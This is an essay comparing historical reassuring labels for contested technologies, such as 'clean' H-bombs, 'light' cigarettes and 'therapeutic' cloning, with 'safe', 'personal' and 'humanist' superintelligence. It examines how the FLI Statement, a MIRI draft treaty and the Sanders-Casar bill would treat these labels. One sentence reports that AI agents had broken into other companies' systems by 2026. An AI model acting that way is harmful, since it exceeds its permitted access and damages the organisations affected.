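No legislature has yet ruled on "safe", "personal" or "humanist" superintelligence, but lawmakers have ruled on other contested things described with reassuring adjectives, including hydrogen bombs, cloned embryos and cigarettes. Sometimes they exempted the version the adjective described, and sometimes they banned it along with the rest or banned the adjective itself.

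### "Clean" hydrogen bombs

The label "clean" seems to have started inside the American weapons program. In April 1955 a general at the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the country's nuclear weapons, asked about the prospects for such a bomb. The reply from Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory (1955) referred to "so-called 'clean' weapons". The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, publicized the idea in July 1956, during a series of tests in the Pacific. Time's *Measured Fall Out* quoted him as saying the results were important from "a humanitarian aspect" as well as a military one. The physicist Ralph Lapp replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with an article called "The 'Humanitarian' H-Bomb".

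People already feared fallout by then, so the label "clean" was a response to existing criticism. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test had contaminated inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. According to Grams (2021), the weapons laboratories received orders between that test series and the next to design bombs with as few fission by-products as possible. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, found that the State Department had seen a need to "reduce the moral stigma" of atomic weapons even earlier, by the spring of 1953.

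The word "clean" had a criterion when applied to hydrogen bombs. These bombs get their energy partly from fission, which splits heavy atoms, and partly from fusion, which joins light ones. Fission leaves most of the radioactive debris, so a bomb that relies more on fusion is cleaner. Eisenhower (1957), in *The President's News Conference*, told reporters that American bombs were already "96 percent clean", with only 4% of the fallout of the original bomb, and that the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller expected to make completely clean ones.

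A low fission percentage did not make a bomb small. A five-megaton bomb that drew 4% of its energy from fission would still release 200 kilotons from fission, about thirteen times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Its blast and heat would be no smaller than those of a dirty bomb of the same yield. The Atomic Energy Commission (1957) openly described its goal as "maximum effect in the immediate area of the target" with less fallout elsewhere. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, called the whole discussion stupid because a weapon that did a dirty job could not be clean. Eisenhower's staff reminded the president of this remark in a *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957).

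Even specialists could disagree about how much cleaner a clean bomb was. *Memo from Major General Robert Booth* warned against simply comparing the areas that each type of bomb would lethally contaminate, because that comparison assumes people are spread evenly across the land.

In July 1957 Eisenhower offered to let outsiders check the figure by inviting any country to put instruments in the air at a future test. In *The President's News Conference* the following March, Eisenhower (1958) announced that the United Nations would choose scientific observers for a low-fallout explosion that summer. Six countries, including Sweden and Canada, had accepted by mid-July. But there was little foreign interest overall, and Los Alamos and the Defense Department argued that letting foreign scientists analyze the debris would give away design secrets. Eisenhower canceled the demonstration, so other countries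 had to take the figure on trust.

The label also served as an argument against the test ban that critics wanted, because designers could make a completely clean bomb only if they went on testing. One secret memorandum urged Eisenhower to announce, perhaps at the United Nations, that until there was a verified ban, the United States would produce and use only clean weapons as soon as tests made that possible. Here officials did plan to present a labeled version as the acceptable one, but they had practical reasons not to follow through. A 1954 Los Alamos study had suggested that a clean version of one bomb might lose two-thirds to three-quarters of its yield.

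The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. Their 1963 treaty banned all nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with no exception for "clean" bombs, however little fallout they produced.

### The nuclear taboo

The norm against using nuclear weapons makes no exception for clean bombs either, and Tannenwald's history explains why. She defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo is people's belief that using them would be wrong, not the fact that nobody has used them since 1945.

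That belief took time to form. About 86% of Americans surveyed soon after the war approved of the atomic bombings. According to Tannenwald, the Second World War left two precedents. Governments could treat the atomic bomb like the ordinary bombs that had burned Tokyo and Dresden, or like poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War and mostly avoided in the Second. In 1948 a United Nations commission classed atomic weapons with lethal chemical and biological weapons in a new category, "weapons of mass destruction". From 1954 a worldwide protest movement drew attention to radiation, which made the bomb seem more like poison. Soviet propaganda reinforced this association because the Soviet Union wanted to discredit a weapon in which the United States was ahead.

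The Eisenhower administration promoted the opposite view. From October 1953, its policy was to treat nuclear weapons as available for use like other munitions. That month Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues they must "remove the taboo" from nuclear weapons. In 1957 he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that it was now possible "to alter the character of nuclear weapons" and confine their destruction and radiation largely to chosen targets. Dulles was in effect applying the argument for clean bombs to a class of small battlefield weapons, which he wanted out of the new category.

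He failed, and by 1958 Eisenhower was telling him that as much as two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed the administration's nuclear policy. According to Tannenwald, the moral view that a weapon is neutral and its morality depends on how people use it had been competing with the view that nobody may use the weapon at all. The second view won partly because a total prohibition is the easiest line to recognize in a crisis, when each side fears that a small nuclear strike will lead to a larger one.

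A clean bomb threatens that line because it makes nuclear use seem tolerable, so people who object to crossing the line at all can find it more alarming than a more destructive weapon. The neutron bomb raised the same concern in 1977–78. It was a small weapon with less blast and heat but more radiation, and it arguably met the traditional moral requirements for a weapon better than the huge warheads already in the arsenal. Protesters objected that leaders would be more willing to use it, and President Carter did not deploy it.

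Not everyone accepts that there is a taboo. The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks prudence and worry about setting a precedent explain most of the restraint. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argued that the usual explanation, deterrence, is wrong or incomplete. The dispute matters less for the word "clean," because a prudent government also has reason to want a rule without exceptions. Tannenwald also suggests that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed differently or not at all.

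### "Peaceful" nuclear explosions

When a reporter asked what clean bombs meant for the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons, Eisenhower replied that some devices were not necessarily weapons. He said a completely clean explosive could build tunnels or move mountains, and that nobody would want to deny civilization its use. The State Department's *Draft Presidential Statement* added irrigation channels, harbors and access to mineral deposits to the possible uses. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission set up Project Plowshare to develop such uses, naming it after the biblical prophecy of beating swords into plowshares.

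Explosions given this label raised the same fears as bomb tests. Inupiat villagers and biologists opposed a plan to blast out a harbor in Alaska, and the commission shelved it in 1962. That July, the project's Sedan explosion in Nevada dug a crater nearly 400 meters wide and spread fallout over several states. The 1963 treaty then made excavation difficult because it also prohibited underground explosions whose debris drifted across a border.

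"Peaceful" describes a nuclear explosion's purpose, which no instrument can detect. A nuclear device used to dig a canal could also destroy a city, and its designers learn much the same from setting it off as they would from a weapons test.

American officials knew this when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The government's arms control agency wanted "nuclear weapons" to cover every nuclear explosive, while the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to allow peaceful ones. Under the final compromise, countries without nuclear weapons gave up all nuclear explosive devices, whatever their purpose. In return, Article V promised them the benefits of peaceful explosions, which the nuclear powers would carry out at a price that excluded research costs. The treaty therefore accepted the "peaceful" label only for explosives held by countries that already had nuclear weapons.

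India, which never joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called the test peaceful. Raja Ramanna, who had directed the work, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb and that the test was "not all that peaceful". In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union limited each peaceful explosion to 150 kilotons, the same limit they had agreed for weapons tests. This removed one reason to disguise a weapons test as a peaceful explosion, and nobody had to judge what an explosion was for.

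The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would end the exception for peaceful explosions by prohibiting "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". China insisted on keeping the exception until that June, then accepted a clause under which a later conference may reconsider peaceful explosions, provided that no party objects and nobody gains a military benefit. The treaty has not entered into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

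By 1996 few governments still wanted the exception. According to Tannenwald, the United States had abandoned its program in 1974 because of doubts about its feasibility and environmental effects, and because it got in the way of arms control. When engineers used nuclear explosions to release natural gas, for example, the gas came out slightly radioactive. The Soviet Union carried out more peaceful explosions than the United States, over a hundred in all, but stopped in 1988. The economist Thomas Schelling thought the decisive argument was that peaceful explosions would get the world used to nuclear explosions in general. This was also the objection to the neutron bomb, and it would have applied even if the harbors and canals had been a success.

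### "Smart" cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many submunitions fail to explode on landing and may kill a farmer or a child years later. Armies and manufacturers called the better kind of cluster munition "smart" or "sensor-fuzed," terms that no single person coined. In March 2007 the British government announced it would withdraw its "dumb" cluster munitions but keep others.

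Disapproval of cluster munitions was by then decades old, mainly because of American bombing in Laos. It had just increased sharply after Israel fired them into southern Lebanon in 2006, where the United Nations estimated that as many as a million submunitions lay unexploded. In February 2007 Norway opened negotiations to ban cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians". That wording implied that some cluster munitions might cause acceptable harm, and governments argued for the next fifteen months about which ones those were.

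Britain wanted to keep the M85, a submunition with a mechanism meant to destroy it if it failed to explode on impact. Tests had suggested that about 1% or fewer would remain as duds. Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity, examined M85 remnants in Lebanon with the bomb disposal expert Colin King and Norway's defense research institute, and they put the failure rate at about 10%. In May 2008, during the final negotiations in Dublin, Britain agreed to give up the M85.

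The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which governments adopted that month, has no general exception for "smart" or "reliable" weapons. Instead, Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
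- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, so that it becomes inert if it fails to explode.

The limits on number and weight prevent a weapon from covering a field with small bombs, and the two electronic features reduce the danger from those that fail to explode. A weapon that meets every condition is legally not a cluster munition, much as a fake gun is not a gun.

The German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, artillery shells that each carry two large submunitions, both qualify. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon also searches for individual vehicles, so its makers could fairly call it smart. But it does not qualify, because it carries ten canisters that together release forty warheads weighing less than four kilograms each.

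An inspector can count and weigh submunitions, but the treaty sets no maximum failure rate for the exempt ones, a strange omission after the experience with the M85. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the treaty. When the United States sent Ukraine older cluster munitions in 2023, it defended them by citing a failure rate of at most 2.35% from its own tests.

### "Therapeutic" cloning

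Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and within weeks politicians were calling for a ban on cloning people. Many scientists hoped to use the same technique to make cloned human embryos, take stem cells from them after a few days, and perhaps grow tissue that a patient's body would not reject. It is hard to say who first called this "therapeutic" cloning, but in December 1998 two British advisory bodies officially distinguished it from "reproductive" cloning, which is meant to produce a baby.

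The label "therapeutic" was premature, because the technique had not treated anyone. Researchers did not obtain stem cells from a cloned human embryo until 2013, and an earlier South Korean claim to have done so proved fraudulent. The law used a much firmer criterion, which was whether anyone put the embryo into a womb. British law also required a license for embryo research and forbade keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days.

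Both sides disliked the wording. The US President's Council on Bioethics argued in 2002 that all cloning is reproductive in a sense, because it produces an embryo, and that the procedure is hardly therapeutic for the embryo. The council preferred "cloning-for-biomedical-research" and "cloning-to-produce-children". Some supporters wanted to drop the word "cloning" instead. Three prominent scientists recommended "nuclear transplantation" that year in a *Science* article titled "Please Don't Call It Cloning!"

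In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a treaty against reproductive cloning, the one form almost every government opposed. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it also prohibit cloning for research. In November 2003 a committee of the General Assembly voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question. No treaty was ever adopted. In March 2005 the Assembly instead passed a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on members to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", a phrase each government could interpret as it liked.

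Many did so in their national laws. Britain had already made it a crime in 2001 to place a cloned embryo in a woman, while continuing to license research. Belgium, Sweden and Singapore also kept the distinction, and Australia, which had banned all human cloning in 2002, changed its law in 2006 to allow the research. Germany, France, Italy and Canada banned both reproductive and research cloning. The US House of Representatives twice passed a total ban, but the Senate never did, and there is still no federal ban on either.

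### "Light" cigarettes

Cigarette makers began advertising filters and low tar in the 1950s, as studies linked smoking to lung cancer. The US Surgeon General had declared that smoking caused lung cancer in men by the time Philip Morris introduced Marlboro Lights in the early 1970s. "Light" brands then became common, and worried smokers could switch to them instead of quitting.

The cigarette label "light" had a numerical basis, though the government never defined the term. From 1967 the Federal Trade Commission used a machine that took a two-second puff of 35 milliliters every minute and measured the tar and nicotine in the smoke. Companies generally called a cigarette light if it yielded less than about 15 milligrams of tar. Any laboratory with the machine could check a cigarette's tar yield.

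But people don't smoke the way the machine does. Manufacturers lowered the readings partly by putting tiny holes in the filter, which diluted the smoke with air. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips, and took bigger or more frequent puffs to get the nicotine they were used to. In a study published in 2001, Martin Jarvis and colleagues measured a breakdown product of nicotine in the saliva of about 2,000 English smokers. On brands that averaged 0.14 milligrams of nicotine per cigarette by machine, people took in about 1.17 milligrams, eight times as much. The strongest brands averaged 0.91 milligrams by machine, more than six times as much as those brands, but people took in only slightly more nicotine from them, about 1.31 milligrams.

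In a 2004 study of more than 900,000 American adults, Jeffrey Harris and colleagues found the same pattern in deaths. Smokers of medium-, low- and very-low-tar filter cigarettes had about the same risk of dying from lung cancer. Only smokers of high-tar cigarettes without filters had a higher risk.

The US government sued the main tobacco companies for racketeering in 1999. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public and had promoted light cigarettes as less harmful while knowing that smokers compensated by inhaling more deeply or smoking more. She ordered them to stop using "light", "low tar", "mild" and similar words. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009. Brazil and the European Union had already banned such words, and Congress banned them from June 2010 unless a company had special permission.

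To get that permission, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration convincing evidence about actual users. In 2019 the agency allowed a Swedish maker of snus, a tobacco placed under the lip, to advertise that its product carries a lower risk of lung cancer and several other diseases than cigarettes do. Banning the word had less effect on how smokers thought of their brands. Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold, and in a survey a year after the ban, 92% of smokers said they could easily identify their usual brand.

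### Why some exceptions lasted

One explanation for these outcomes is that an exception lasts when outsiders can measure its criterion and that criterion corresponds to the harm people object to.

| Label | Criterion | Could outsiders check it? | Objection it left unanswered | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean" bomb | Less fallout | In principle, but the demonstration never took place | Any nuclear use breaks the taboo | No exception |
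| "Peaceful" explosion | Purpose | No | It develops bombs and makes explosions seem normal | Exception in 1968, removed in the 1996 treaty |
| "Smart" cluster munition | Number, weight, targeting, self-destruction and deactivation | Mostly | Exempt weapons may still fail | Narrow exception |
| "Therapeutic" cloning | No embryo in a womb | Yes, with licensing | Researchers create and destroy embryos | Differs by country |
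| "Light" cigarette | Machine reading | Yes | Smokers inhale about as much as before | Word banned |

The cigarettes show that a measurable criterion is not enough, because the machine gave accurate, repeatable readings of something that hardly affected smokers' health. The M85 had a similar problem. Its low failure rate was measured in tests, but the danger to civilians in Lebanon depended on the failure rate there.

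Cloning gives the best evidence that a label's criterion has to address people's actual objection, because countries judged the same distinction differently. A ban on implanting cloned embryos fully addresses the fear of cloned babies, but not the objection to making embryos in order to destroy them. People who held the second objection had more influence in the countries that banned both reproductive and research cloning. Other differences between countries could also explain their laws. Britain already had a licensing authority and a research industry that wanted the exception, while Germany's strict embryo law dated from 1990, before the dispute over Dolly.

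The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty included an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, which stayed there for decades even though nobody could measure whether an explosion was peaceful. The exception, in Article V, helped persuade countries to give up the bomb. Evidently, an exception can get into law as part of a bargain even if nobody can apply its label reliably.

Bargaining may also explain the cluster munition exemption. Germany, France and Sweden took part in the negotiations and had an interest in shells that would qualify for it. The drafters may have written the limits to fit weapons those governments meant to keep. The limits still excluded a weapon that Britain had wanted to save.

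Even where the exception lasted, the flattering word usually did not appear in the law. The cluster munitions treaty lists physical features and does not describe any weapon as "smart." Britain's 2001 law was called the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, after the kind of cloning it banned. A legislature with a usable criterion has little need for the adjective, and having coined it does not help a developer whose product fails the criterion.

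Five cases cannot establish a rule, particularly when they were chosen with their outcomes already known. In hindsight, it is easy to find fault with a failed label's criterion. Famous disputes also over-represent failure, because people stop seeing a label as a defense once it works. For example, "unleaded gasoline" has a measurable criterion, and lead was the harm in question, but hardly anyone now hears the label as an attempt to protect gasoline from its critics.

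These labels are also imperfect models of a pre-emptive defense, because several of them followed the criticism they answered. The public feared fallout before the clean bomb, evidence about lung cancer came before light cigarettes, and people had condemned cluster munitions for a generation before Britain divided them into dumb and smart. "Therapeutic" cloning came closer to a pre-emptive defense. The public was already hostile to cloned babies in 1998, but British scientists and officials could put their distinction forward before most legislatures had decided what to do about research embryos. Plowshare also began early, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The law recognized both of these early distinctions, at least for a time, but it also recognized the later one for cluster munitions.

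## How proposed bans on superintelligence would treat each label

The main proposals to ban superintelligence set their own criteria and mostly ignore flattering labels, as lawmakers did when they exempted some cluster munitions and some cloned embryos. Two of the proposals would eventually allow superintelligence, but they would not let its developer decide when it qualified.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

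The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support the project. An introductory note describes the target as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition and narrower than the one in the institute's press release, which requires only "most" tasks. The note also separates superintelligence from "innovative AI tools", which the institute welcomes.

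The Statement's website lists 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, reported almost 65,000 days after the launch.

The signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. They don't all want the same outcome. In comments that Hardin collected, Bengio described what scientists must work out to "safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry saw "simply no need" to pursue it. Bengio would apparently accept a superintelligence that met the statement's conditions. Fry might not want one at all, but he could still sign because the statement includes no prediction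 about whether anyone will ever meet those conditions.

Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, but the institute called it a ban in its newsletter. In *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, a page of ready-made social media posts, the campaign asks people to oppose the "reckless development" of superintelligence. On its website, the institute describes a coalition "against unsafe superintelligence". So the campaigners use qualifying words too. Like the name of Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, the phrase "unsafe superintelligence" distinguishes safe from unsafe kinds, though the campaigners use it to name the kind they oppose.

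### Responses from the three companies

Suleyman did not sign the Statement. Davies (2025), in *Leading AI, business, and media figures call for a slowdown*, noted his absence and quoted his remark that "until we can prove unequivocally that it is [safe], we shouldn't be inventing it". According to Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*, the Statement's website also printed comments from him and other prominent people who had not signed. His remark is close to the Statement's first condition, but he did not specify who would have to accept the proof and did not mention public consent. He announced his superintelligence team fifteen days after the Statement appeared.

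The press release and the news coverage do not name Sutskever or Zuckerberg among the signatories either. The Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts signatures by employer and lists none from current Meta staff. The institute's newsletter, however, had mentioned AI researchers from Meta, perhaps counting former employees. The count includes six people at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, none in corporate leadership. It does not cover Microsoft or Safe Superintelligence.

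Meta's employees were more willing to sign a milder statement, which asked the US government for a framework to slow AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list of signatories, included 62 Meta employees among its 1,134 names in July 2026. But AI agents had broken into other companies' systems by then, so these employees may have become more worried since the previous autumn. They may also have found it easier to ask for a slower pace than to call for a ban on their employer's stated goal.

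None of the three companies appears to have replied to the Statement directly. Zuckerberg came closest in August 2026, when he said the real question was who would have access.

### The Statement applied to each label

Calling a superintelligence "safe" would not be enough to satisfy the Statement, though the label sounds like what the Statement would permit. If Safe Superintelligence announced that it knew how to build one, it would first have to persuade scientists in general, which would mean showing them research it has kept secret. It would then need the public's support. People might refuse even a perfectly controllable superintelligence because they expected to lose their jobs to it, a harm that Sutskever's "safe like nuclear safety" leaves out.

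The timing of the company's safety work would also be a problem. The Statement's signatories want to prohibit development as well as release, so the consensus has to come before anyone builds superintelligence. Sutskever expected the most important safety work to happen after his company had reached its research goal, which would be too late unless that goal falls short of superintelligence. He has more recently hoped for an AI that cares about all sentient life, which might meet the Statement's requirement that superintelligence be developed "safely" but not the requirement that it be developed "controllably".

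The Statement does not define "broad consensus" or name anyone to declare that one exists, so a developer could assemble a panel of sympathetic experts and announce that the condition had been met. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the policy writer Dean Ball and others had criticized the lack of detail about how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. That is a fair defense of an open letter, but until someone works them out, whoever chooses the experts could decide what counts as "safe."

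"Personal" meets neither condition. The prohibition would cover Meta's agents if they outperformed everyone at nearly everything, no matter how many people had one, and would not apply if they were only good at secretarial work. The label could still help Meta win public support, because Zuckerberg's promise to distribute superintelligence addresses the worry about concentrated power. In the institute's poll, 65% of respondents considered the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, almost as many as the 66% who chose human extinction. Meta would need to persuade the public that it had really given up power, and would still need scientists' agreement.

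The prohibition would not cover "humanist" superintelligence if it is truly domain-specific, because the Statement targets more general systems. The institute's press release even favors something similar: controllable tools for "specific problems in health, energy, education, and beyond". Two weeks later, Suleyman gave three examples of his own, which were medicine, clean energy and a companion that helps people learn. These are common examples, so the overlap may be a coincidence.

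The Statement would prohibit a system that *can* outperform everyone, whereas Suleyman wrote that humanist superintelligence is not *designed* to do so. If Microsoft used a general system only in hospitals, the system would still be able to do other work, so the prohibition would cover it. It is less clear whether the prohibition would cover a collection of specialized systems. The collection would count as superintelligence under the press release's looser definition once it beat everyone at most tasks, but the Statement's own note sets a higher bar.

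### The wording of the poll

The poll that accompanied the Statement also allowed for a permitted version. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report, summarizes four positions on superhuman AI:

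- Nobody should ever develop it.
- Developers should build it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe.
- Developers should build it through normal business processes.
- Developers should build it as quickly as possible.

The 64% figure that the campaign publicized combines the first two positions. Since 30% chose "never", about 34% would accept superhuman AI once somebody had confirmed it was safe. These two groups disagree about whether any kind of superintelligence should exist, and a developer with a convincing claim to safety might win over the second group.

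The campaign's summaries also made the wording more specific than the survey's. Hardin wrote that the 64% wanted "scientific agreement" on safety, but the option in the full report doesn't specify who would confirm it, so a respondent could have had the developer's own engineers in mind. A separate question asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. Respondents' top choices were international scientific organizations, government regulators and independent scientific organizations, with the companies building it fourth. Most people therefore probably would not leave the judgment to Meta or Microsoft, although the 15% of respondents who knew least about AI put the companies first.

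In the poll, 5% chose the fourth option, "as quickly as possible". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes this as support for "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". But about 11% chose normal business processes, which some of them may have understood as the status quo. The pollsters classed another 16% as ambiguous.

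Before answering, poll respondents read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it. They were not shown any developer's qualifying label, so the poll cannot show whether people would have responded more favorably to "personal superintelligence".

Offering people a safe alternative seems to matter. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) reports that a majority of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026 preferred measures for the safe deployment of AI to either an outright ban or no regulation. The question concerned AI in general, not just superintelligence, and the institute that commissioned the survey also works on AI policy. Still, a developer that wants to avoid a ban would benefit from presenting its product as the safe middle option.

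### Limits on computing power

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out what a prohibition like the Statement's might look like as a treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. In their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts the training of new AI systems. The restrictions depend on how much computing a developer uses, counted in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer:

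| Computing used in training | Treatment under the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. To enforce the limit, the coalition would track AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites.

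The developer's purpose would hardly matter under this draft agreement. If Microsoft used 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model only on medical scans, it would break the limit unless the negotiators added an exception for medicine. MAI-DxO could presumably keep running on OpenAI's o3, an older general model, because Scher and colleagues want to preserve the use of existing AI. The Statement, by contrast, would exempt the medical model because it is narrow.

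"Personal" would matter only if it meant that the model ran on a person's own computer. Someone running a small open model at home would stay well under the chip limit, but Meta's service for billions of people would have to run in monitored data centers, and Meta could not train a much stronger model for it.

The label "safe" would not help a developer either. The draft also restricts research that advances AI toward superintelligence, because better algorithms make AI more capable with the same computing power. That could include Sutskever's work on generalization, even if he is right that it would make AI easier to align. Scher and colleagues would lift the halt once developers can build superintelligence safely, which they think might take decades. The governing council would initially consist of the United States and China, so those two governments would have the most say in deciding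 when that was possible.

Computing limits are much easier to check than a developer's intentions. But like the machine readings for light cigarettes, they can become a poor measure of the harm. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations in a few years will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount today, so the draft agreement also needs limits on research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

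### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law banning superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The proposal's definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is broad enough to include AGI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and its president said the model might qualify as AGI, so the ban could have covered a product already on sale.

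Sanders and Casar introduced a narrower version on 23 September, according to their press release, published in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence | When developers could build it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | After scientific consensus and public buy-in |
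| MIRI draft agreement | AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | Once they can do so safely |
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Never |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September | AI that exceeds humans across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Never |

None of these definitions uses "safe", "personal" or "humanist". The Sanders and Casar bill would treat "safe" most strictly, because its ban is permanent whatever a developer proves. The sponsors have described the ban in terms of control. In the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Casar wanted to prohibit "AI systems too powerful to control". A company with a controllable superintelligence might argue that the sponsors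 never meant to ban it, but the first half of the bill's definition depends only on how well the system performs.

The second half could cover a specialized system. An AI that only designed viruses might be worse than a human at almost everything else and still be able to destroy humanity. A "humanist" biology system would therefore need limits on what it could do as well as on its field. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human input. That provision would be a problem for Meta, because Zuckerberg thinks a laboratory that gives up self-improvement will fall behind.

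The bill also has a computing threshold, but only for a temporary pause. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* puts it at 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's limit. Nobody could train or modify a system above that threshold, whatever its label, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

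An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, comes closer to Microsoft's distinction. Its definition of artificial superintelligence lists long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarizes legislation. If a system needs both to qualify, Microsoft could argue that its own falls outside the definition, since Suleyman promises to limit autonomy. The argument would depend on how much autonomy the system had in practice, which a regulator could test without deciding whether the system was humanist.

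Neither the Senate nor the House version of the Sanders and Casar bill had left committee by mid-November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and President Trump opposes it. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the United Nations in September. He also ordered that government documents use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. If officials call every chatbot "super intelligence", voters may find it harder to tell what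 a ban on superintelligence would prohibit.

Sanders's office used the companies' promises against them, not their labels. It quoted Meta's earlier promise to "stop development" if its technology outgrew the company's ability to operate it safely, along with similar promises from OpenAI and Anthropic, and presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to them. This is an attempt at rhetorical entrapment, for which a promise to stop under a stated condition is much more useful than the word "personal".

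## Whether the labels show that developers expected a norm

Sanders and the others who proposed bans ignored the three labels, but a developer could still have chosen one as a defense and overestimated how well it would work. Whether the labels show that developers expected a norm depends on what Sutskever, Zuckerberg and Suleyman believed when they chose them. Companies have little reason to announce a defensive motive, so the evidence has to come from wording, dates and what each company was willing to give up.

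### Four premises

The anticipation reading combines four claims, and some can be true of a label when others are false:

- The developer chose the adjective to set its project apart from superintelligence as such.
- It did this because it expected people to condemn the pursuit of superintelligence as such.
- The condemnation it expected was a norm and not just ordinary unpopularity.
- The adjective gives lawmakers or other rule-makers terms for describing a permitted version.

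Suleyman explicitly set his project apart, writing that he thinks of it as humanist superintelligence "to clearly indicate this isn't about some directionless technological goal". Zuckerberg contrasted his version with a *centralized* superintelligence belonging to someone else, and he has never avoided using "superintelligence" without a qualifier. In his August 2026 essay for Meta, he wrote "personal superintelligence" about a dozen times and used the noun without "personal" roughly three times as often. Sutskever's founding statement also began with the unqualified noun, announcing that superintelligence was within reach. He then distinguished safe superintelligence from other kinds, as any safety researcher might.

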